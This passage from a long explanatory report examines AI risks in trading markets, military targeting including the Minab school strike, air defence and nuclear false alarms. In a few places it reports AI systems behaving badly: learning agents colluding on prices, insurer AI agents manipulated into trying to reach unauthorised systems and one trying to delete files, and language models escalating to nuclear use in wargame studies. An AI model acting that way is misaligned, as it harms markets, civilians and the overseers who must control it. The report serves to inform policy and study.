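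Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, may do the same. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites a simulation by Cont and Xiong in which learning market makers settled on a wider gap between buying and selling prices than competition would produce. The wider gap matters for crashes as well as fairness, because a market with less competitive bids may have less depth, and so a higher k, when an error occurs.

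It is unclear how readily this would happen outside a simulation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two sellers of goods, not securities. The programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of runs they had learned to punish a one-round price cut enough to make it unprofitable. At one decision a second, 50,000 rounds would take about 14 hours. But real markets have many more participants and much more noise. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that some earlier results disappeared when researchers added noise, and that collusion might be harder to sustain with better learning algorithms.

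### What international bodies expect

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found little evidence of generative AI trading entirely on its own. In the June 2026 draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the FSB also reported that firms are exploring agents that scan the news, then generate trading signals, then prepare orders. Older machine learning methods are already common in high-speed trading. The FSB also warned in the draft that shared models, data and suppliers could amplify herding in a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026).

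The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 predicted that AI would improve risk management and market depth in normal times but make markets faster and more volatile under stress. It found that funds run with AI traded far more often than other actively managed funds, and that some traded even more during the turmoil of March 2020. These funds were few and small, so the evidence is only suggestive.

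The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and then act in ways that make stress more likely, without anyone intending it. The committee was also concerned that firms using similar models would take similar positions. The Bank's 2024 survey of UK financial firms had found that only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions, so these were warnings about risks that could develop as the technology is used more widely.

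Even a small AI error can start a serious fall if many investors are already close to selling. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, warned that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly correction. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) also urged caution about the most advanced AI.

### Four safeguards, from one order to the whole market

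If an AI agent mistakenly issues an order to sell 100,000 shares instead of 1,000, the first safeguard is a check before the order leaves the broker. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders beyond preset credit and capital limits, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Knight's $12 million penalty came from the first case under this rule (SEC, 2013).

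A pre-trade check is the only safeguard that can prevent the first bad trade. It works equally well for a human, a conventional program or an AI agent, because it tests the order and not the reasoning behind it. For the same reason, it does not stop a foolish order that stays within the limits. The E-mini sale in 2010 was intentional, and each of the smaller orders that made it up was valid. A minimum price would have slowed the sale, but the investor had not set one.

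If bad orders get through, a kill switch can stop the program. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* concludes from the case that firms need controls that halt a system when it malfunctions. The switch should trip automatically when losses, positions or the number of orders pass a limit. The FSB's draft also describes versions that return control to people in stages.

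A firm that stops a trading program still holds the positions the program built up. If the program was a market maker, stopping it also removes its bids from the market. One firm can do this safely, but if fifty do it at the same time, they remove much of the market's depth. Similarly, data centres that disconnect from the power grid to protect themselves can disturb its voltage.

The third safeguard is a price band on each security. US exchanges reject trades too far from a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, usually more than 5% away for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Regulators introduced this system after the flash crash, and it would have prevented the trades at a penny.

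The last safeguard is a halt across all US stock exchanges. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% the exchanges close for the day. (The first two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.)

| Safeguard | What triggers it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check before an order | Order size, price, repetition, credit or capital limit | Misses bad orders within the limits |
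| Kill switch | A program's losses, positions or order rate | Leaves completed trades in place and may remove buyers |
| Price band | A sharp move in one security | May separate the prices of related securities |
| Market-wide halt | A large fall in the S&P 500 | Acts late and may encourage selling beforehand |

### How the halts performed under stress

On 24 August 2015, worries about China caused heavy selling as US markets opened. The price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities that day. Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Market makers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With trading paused in some funds and some shares, they could not reliably calculate that value or protect themselves against losses, so many stopped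 bidding.

One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter, although the index was never down by much more than 5%. A market-wide halt would have required the index to fall by 7%. Each trading pause followed its rule, but together the pauses made some prices less accurate. Exchanges later coordinated how they reopen trading after a pause, which addressed part of the problem. AI is not known to have played any part in the episode.

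A more basic objection is that investors sell faster as a halt approaches, because they want to get out before the market closes. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the model, a 1% fall might normally prompt $500 million of sales but $900 million when a halt is near, which raises k from 0.5 to 0.9.

China's experience in January 2016 supports the objection. Its new rules halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about two minutes. Regulators suspended the rules that evening, after four days of trading.

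Circuit breakers worked better in the United States in March 2020, when falls during the pandemic triggered the 7% halt on four days. The index never fell as far as the next threshold, 13%, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed trading, and found no significant magnet effect. Its members had a stake in the system, and four days are a small sample, but the difference from China is plausible. The first two US thresholds are six percentage points apart, compared with two in China, so investors returning from the first halt had less reason to fear that the market would soon close for the day.

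Trading halts seem worth having if the thresholds are far enough apart and related securities can reopen together. They might not work as well with many AI traders, because a program that learns from past crashes could learn to sell just before a threshold, and do so faster than people did in 2016. But a 15-minute halt is long enough for staff to find and switch off a faulty program.

### How supervisors treat AI agents in late 2026

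The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published final guidance on 15 October 2026 that advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The June draft had suggested treating agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB dropped that idea and now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, because a manager who thinks of an agent as a junior colleague may expect it to stop and ask when something looks odd.

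DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) sets out 12 voluntary practices. In one of its case studies, a life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

In the United States, banking regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026. Ren and colleagues note that the new version excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. Banks therefore lack specific federal guidance on validating agents, though the market access rule still applies to any order an agent sends through a broker. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026).

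In a September letter, 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to go further, with federal oversight of safety testing and a government-led response to incidents, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts their position with that of the federal banking agencies.

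The European Union relies more on its existing rules for trading algorithms. Firms must test their algorithms before use, check orders and monitor trading in real time. Ren and colleagues report that the EU's markets regulator holds firms fully responsible even for algorithms they bought from someone else, and extends its expectations on governance and explanation to AI.

The industry prefers flexible guidance. In response to the June draft, the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, asked the FSB not to let its examples become prescriptive requirements (GFMA, 2026). JPMorgan Chase told the FSB that many practices for governing agents are still new and that firms apply them unevenly. This is a good reason not to write every technical detail into law, but it does little to justify leaving basic order limits optional.

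The FSB's draft suggested requiring human approval for agents' transactions above a certain value. This rule would catch a single huge order but would not have helped at Knight, where the average trade was about 100 shares. The threshold must also apply to the running total of an agent's trades, and the agent must be unable to send more orders while it waits for approval.

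## Military targeting and air defence

Armed forces commonly require a person to approve a strike. This gives little protection if that person relies on the same wrong information as the software or has only minutes to check it.

### From sensor data to weapon release

A planned strike starts with data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports. Image-recognition software can mark a vehicle or building that people have missed. Analysts then have to identify the object and determine whether the laws of war permit attacking it. In the United States, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of potential targets. Each entry has its own number, and military agencies and commands have to keep the intelligence behind it current, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

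| Step | What software can do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Mark vehicles and buildings in images | Whether to investigate further |
| Identification | Combine reports about the same object | What it is and whether it is a lawful target |
| Nomination | Propose targets and rank them | Which targets go on the list |
| Review | Flag old or conflicting intelligence | Whether the evidence is good enough |
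| Release | Pass the approved order to a crew | Whether to strike |

A mistake at the identification step passes through all the later ones unless somebody goes back to the original evidence.

The main US software for this work is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained AI to recognise objects in drone video. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, and that the Pentagon gave it long-term status in March. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven during the campaign.

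Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes. By that description, its role is only advisory, which is the lowest degree of authority.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name. Of these, 123 were children, all aged 13 or younger.

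Other death tolls differ. In April, a local prosecutor replaced an earlier figure of 168 deaths with 156. A CNN report from March, carried by KSL as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, gives 182, which is the sum of the 168 children and 14 teachers that Iranian state media reported, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Airwars' figure is probably the most reliable because it is based on names, and the group looked for independent sources for those on the official list.

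Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that accurate guided munitions hit the site, so the missiles appear to have worked as intended. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school also had a public website (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*).

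The evidence of American responsibility is strong, though the government has not formally accepted it. In March an unnamed US official said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. President Trump had at first suggested that Iran was to blame. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November.

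### What officials said about the cause

In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation that cited officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review of a strike on an Iranian school. The officials described outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation.

US databases still listed the whole compound as military, although a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Bloomberg reported that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. In a July letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) also refers to the analyst's concerns and asks about the "preselected lists of targets" for the first strikes.

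The officials said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

The campaign also left little time for checking, as US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven cut the time staff needed to prepare and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some of Central Command's staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

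Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first point reasonably describes the company's duties, but it does not establish whether officers understood those limits. Nobody would have been checking for old intelligence if officers thought the software was doing so and Palantir did not.

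CNN reported a somewhat different failure. Its sources said senior commanders had, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. In The New Arab's summary, these alerts were in the Pentagon's target-development platform. Both reports could be true if the alerts were in a database and Maven did not repeat them. If the platform was Maven, the accounts conflict. Better software would help if the warning was missing, but might do little if commanders chose to ignore it.

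AI therefore does not appear to have caused the original error. People had classified the site as military years earlier, and the record was wrong before Maven processed it. AI probably contributed by making a very fast campaign possible and by giving some staff false confidence that a check was taking place. The evidence for this comes from unnamed officials, and Erfan's headline overstates it. No public evidence shows that Claude proposed or assessed the school as a target.

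### Changes since the strike

Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises later Bloomberg reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Planners also use more public information and must review and refresh planned targets more thoroughly before a strike.

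These changes address the failure at Minab fairly directly, since public images and the school's website contradicted the database. But Maven still cannot correct an outdated entry in the military's main databases. If an analyst corrects a mistake in one system but the old entry remains in another, the next planner may find the old entry, as apparently happened after 2019.

The Pentagon was also moving to restore up to half of the roles Hegseth had cut, according to Raw Story's *Hegseth's swagger meets a reckoning as Pentagon moves to unwind 'pugnacious' purge* (2026), which relies on The Atlantic. Restoring staff may matter as much as changing the software, because somebody needs time to investigate each inconsistency Maven flags.

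### More targets, less time for each

Suppose a targeting system proposes 1,000 targets a day and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. Ten reviewers who each work ten hours a day would have six minutes per target.

AI can make each proposal more accurate and still increase the total number of mistakes. The table uses invented figures to compare a slower manual process with two AI systems, with the same ten reviewers checking the proposals from each.

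| Process | Targets a day | Correct | Wrong targets a day | Review time for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 100 | 95% | 5 | 60 minutes |
| AI | 1,000 | 98% | 20 | 6 minutes |
| Better AI | 2,000 | 99% | 20 | 3 minutes |

If reviewers catch 80% of the errors when they have an hour per target but only 30% when they have six minutes, the manual process leaves one wrong target a day and the first AI system leaves 14. A wrong target may be an empty warehouse rather than a civilian target. But even a small error rate produces many wrong targets in a long campaign. According to O'Connor, US and Israeli forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first month of the Iran war. An error rate of 2% would mean 260 wrong targets, though nobody has published the real rate.

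Reviewers could divide their time unevenly. If they spent two minutes on each of 900 apparently simple targets, they would have 42 minutes for each of the other 100. The danger is that they could wrongly sort a target as simple. They could have done so with the Minab school if they had relied on a database that listed it as part of a naval base. To sort the targets, they need a source independent of that database, such as a current map of schools and hospitals.

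Extra time also doesn't help a reviewer who only rereads the incorrect record. This is a common-cause failure, because the proposal and the check depend on the same database. A reviewer with six minutes and a recent satellite image would have been more likely to find the playground than one with an hour and only the old entry.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Witnesses gave Congress a similar warning in September about relying on human approval, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A commander can avoid the problem by limiting the number of targets to what the staff can review, but this slows the campaign. The delay matters least for fixed buildings chosen before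 a war, which will usually still be there a day later.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Air defence crews have to decide quickly, because an incoming missile may arrive within a minute or two. Software therefore classifies each radar track, and in some modes it fires unless a person intervenes. The US Patriot system worked like this during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. It used conventional rules, not machine learning, so its mistakes were not failures of AI in the modern sense.

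On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad. They covered many kinds of missile from around the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have, and a descending aircraft could fit them.

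Other protections also failed. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the Patriot's electronic query and marked the aircraft as friendly, was probably not working. The battery lacked communications that would have given its crew a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew, trained to react quickly and trust the system, had about a minute to decide. According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

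Two days later a US F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot as largely automatic, noted that operators had learned to trust its software, and recommended more human oversight and control. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. With two million chances, an error rate of one in a million would produce two such errors.

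The Patriot crews had some reason to trust the system, because it also engaged real Iraqi missiles and a crew that waits for certainty may be killed. People in laboratory studies of automation bias show the same readiness to accept a machine's output. But narrower rules or a working radio link might have saved the Tornado's crew even if the operators had been just as trusting.

At Minab the target was a building, and the strike could have waited. In both cases, people accepted a classification without an independent source to check it against, but only the Patriot crew had a strong reason to decide immediately.

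### Whether AI increases or reduces civilian harm

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation published with The Intercept, examined US operations in Somalia, where Project Maven's AI arrived in December 2017. It found that civilian harm increased afterwards, and it found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This challenges the claim that better detection automatically makes strikes safer.

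The finding does not show that AI caused the increase. President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, and the number of strikes the US military reported rose from 35 in 2017 to 63 in 2019. If the average harm per strike had stayed the same, the additional strikes alone would have raised total harm by 80%. Looser rules could also have raised the harm per strike by allowing attacks on weaker evidence.

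A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and in similar places. Outsiders cannot do this because the number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms remains classified. The study is therefore decent evidence that harm did not fall by a large amount, but only weak evidence about the effect of AI itself.

Shabibi also describes a case in which AI reportedly had a more direct role. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and badly injured a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander mistook it for a threat.

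Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, argues that AI could help if militaries asked for the right tools. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He told O'Connor that AI that only copies existing tasks can make such errors faster, and that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent harm. He also wants militaries to assess the effects of strikes afterwards, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a tool has reduced harm or increased it.

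Earlier disasters support Lewis's view of the problem. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, after analysts mistook an aid worker's errands for preparations for a bombing. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. AI is not known to have contributed to the Kabul strike and had no part in the attack on the airliner. A program that flagged the contradictory evidence might have helped in either case, if the analysts or crew had paid attention to it.

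Minab offers similar support, because comparing the target record with later satellite images could have exposed the mistake. But these arguments concern what AI might have prevented. There is very little public evidence that it has reduced civilian deaths in actual operations, and the changes to Maven are too recent to provide any. AI seems most likely to reduce harm when commanders use the time it saves to check targets, and most likely to increase it when they strike more targets instead.

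### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise this judgement by choosing where, when and against what kind of target a weapon will operate, so the directive does not always require a human in the loop.

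According to the Federation of American Scientists, the first version of the directive, from 2012, defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on. Such weapons need realistic testing and must keep an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or get further instructions. Senior officials must review them before development and again before use, unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers systems that defend bases against sudden missile attacks under an operator's supervision, which is roughly the job Patriot did in 2003.

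Maven largely falls outside these requirements because it recommends targets and people decide whether to strike them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain from data to strike as a weapon system. This approach would fit the evidence from Minab better than a rule based only on who makes the final decision. Just Security, a law and policy journal, published a more cautious view that the directive needs tighter definitions but not an overhaul.

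On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update by 3 September, within 90 days, and a review every year thereafter. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text was apparently still in force. The memorandum's stated aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Gallego's office. Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if it shortened testing or limited human judgement. A yearly review is sensible for technology that changes this fast, but its value depends on whether it also covers failures in use.

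The Pentagon's capacity to oversee AI has lagged behind its plans. As of February 2026, the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The department also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should start work by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

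Congress could write some limits into law. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill contains rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, while the House committee's version mainly tells the Pentagon to update its directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the proposals' final passage as uncertain.

### UN talks on autonomous weapons

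Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting possible elements of an agreement. In broad terms, the draft would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and limit the others, for example by restricting their targets and the area and duration of their use.

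In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The group's mandate called for a report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a few military powers can block a binding result. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in early December. Supporters can also pursue a treaty through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations, but states that build the most advanced weapons might then refuse to join.

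Governments also use different standards for human involvement. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, compares the American wording with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies how much time a reviewer needs or what evidence they must see. A treaty with similar wording could still forbid some dangerous weapons, but it might not have prevented the Minab strike, which commanders had approved. A more useful rule for that case would require a recent check against an independent source before each planned strike, and a record of who did the check.

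## Nuclear warning and crises between states

A false missile warning is dangerous because a state may respond as if the attack were real. A software fault that one side mistook for an attack could start crisis escalation, the step-by-step worsening of a conflict between states. The best-documented false alarms came from conventional computers and a satellite sensor, and did not involve AI.

### Short deadlines and mutual suspicion

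By the 1970s, US satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the Soviet Union, but radar gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles launched from submarines near the US coast. These figures come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on US false alarms.

How quickly a false alarm can cause harm depends on a government's own plans. A government prepared to retaliate after an attack can wait to see whether any warheads land, but one that plans to launch before its missiles are destroyed must decide before the warheads would arrive, even if none are coming. The United States built this second option, known as launch under attack, into its war plans in the late 1970s. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argues that it weakened the important safeguard of confirming an attack before responding.

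Each side also watches the other. If one country's bomber crews start their engines because of a false alarm, the other may detect this and raise its own alert, which seems to confirm the original warning. Similarly, falling share prices can prompt selling that lowers them further. After two false alarms in June 1980, reporters asked whether the two sides' alerts could escalate in this way, and an unnamed US defence official would not rule it out.

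Automation would leave less time to interrupt the exchange. If each side takes ten minutes to respond to the other, six responses take an hour, and the leaders can telephone each other in the meantime. If software responds in ten seconds, the same six responses take one minute.

Bad advice could have a similar effect even if every sensor worked. In 1983 Soviet leaders worried that a planned NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for an invasion. If an AI system's advice supported such a fear, it could persuade a leader to raise the alert level, and the other side would then have to interpret the change.

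### November 1979: a test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at the US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a mass Soviet attack. In a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter that a simulated attack meant for testing had entered the live warning display. The same false data appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles.

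NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without President Carter aboard. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at 3 a.m. reporting 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, a third call informed Brzezinski that the warning was an error one minute before he meant to telephone Carter.

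The alarm ended because independent data contradicted it. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches, and their readings reached SAC and the Pentagon directly as well as through NORAD. Brown wrote that officers there noticed the contradiction within a minute and that participants in a conference call judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

A later National Security Archive posting gives a more worrying account, in which NORAD concluded eight minutes into the alarm that an attack was under way. Brown had good reason to reassure the president, so his account of the timing may be too favourable. Even six minutes would have used up most or all of the warning time for a submarine attack.

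The error also damaged relations between the two governments. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially troubled by press reports that nobody had told top US leaders about it at the time. In its reply, the US government called parts of his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow complained about the reply's tone.

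### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to other command centres to check that the lines worked. The messages normally reported zero missiles, but in 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of nuclear forces, reconstructed what followed minute by minute on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023).

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Two minutes later SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines. By 2:28 NORAD had reported that no sensor had detected anything, and SAC soon had the crews shut down their engines. But false counts kept appearing, including 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference, although the command posts already believed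 the data were wrong. The Pacific command's airborne headquarters took off two minutes later. The conference ended at 2:57.

The sensors again detected nothing, which prevented anything worse, but people took half an hour to act fully on that information. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little when the staff follow checklists that assume an attack could come at any minute. He also asks what would happen if the false picture came from a sophisticated AI program instead of a simple counter. A call to NORAD might not settle the matter if nobody there knew how the program had produced the picture.

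The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Some SAC crews started their engines again, according to the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the centre that checked such warnings, decided it was a false alarm. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) infer from the positions of the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana that the probable cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds above the base.

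Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground-based radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. Petrov's centre passed confirmed warnings to a higher command, so other officers might still have stopped a mistaken launch if he had wrongly confirmed this one.

His reasoning about numbers worked partly by luck. The American screens in 1979 and 1980 showed hundreds or thousands of missiles, and the same rule would have made those warnings look real. Checking a separate sensor would have exposed the error in all three cases. The Soviet Union apparently drew that lesson, because the next year it began using another satellite that viewed the missile fields from a different angle, so that the same reflection could not cause a false alarm.

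### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there will be about 100 false alarms and one real attack. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 1%

| Situation | Chance of attack that day | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
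|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, ordinary day | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| One sensor, severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Two independent sensors must agree, ordinary day | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |
| Two sensors must agree but share a tenth of their false alarms, ordinary day | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 9% |

An alarm is more believable in a crisis because an attack is more likely, even though the sensor is no more accurate. But nobody can measure how likely an attack is. If the real chance is still 1 in 100,000 and suspicious leaders believe it is 1 in 1,000, they will think an alarm that is almost certainly false has an even chance of being real.

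A second sensor helps greatly, but only if it fails for different reasons than the first. An AI program that combines several sensors into one assessment could reduce false alarms, but it could also add a new fault that distorts the readings from all of them. It would be safer if officers could also see each sensor's readings separately, as they could during the 1979 NORAD false alarm.

The assumed false alarm rate is also optimistic. In 1979 and 1980, US command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 routine conferences a year about real signals, such as missile tests, and judged that fewer than 100 of these events a year might threaten North America. NORAD estimated that its equipment also sent false data two or three times a year. AI might filter such events better, but its developers have no real nuclear attacks to train or test it on, so they would have to estimate the 99% detection rate from simulations.

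### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also tested what language models would do if they made the decisions in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model play eight invented nations for 14 turns. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each.

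In the study, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7% of its actions, and once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." All five models are long out of date, but later studies have followed its pattern.

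Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. Each then chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and did not have to do what it had announced. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won the game.

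At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and threats of large-scale nuclear attack occurred in 76% of games. No model made a concession, although eight of the options allowed one. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only 25% of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. Deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The result is still worrying because leaders in a nuclear crisis may have only minutes to decide.

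All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule meant to imitate accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more extreme. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents and objects that they could only escalate the conflict. This is a fair criticism of the headline results. An accident could also turn a nuclear threat into nuclear use, so the 95% figure may overstate how often the models chose nuclear use.

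### Later tests gave different results

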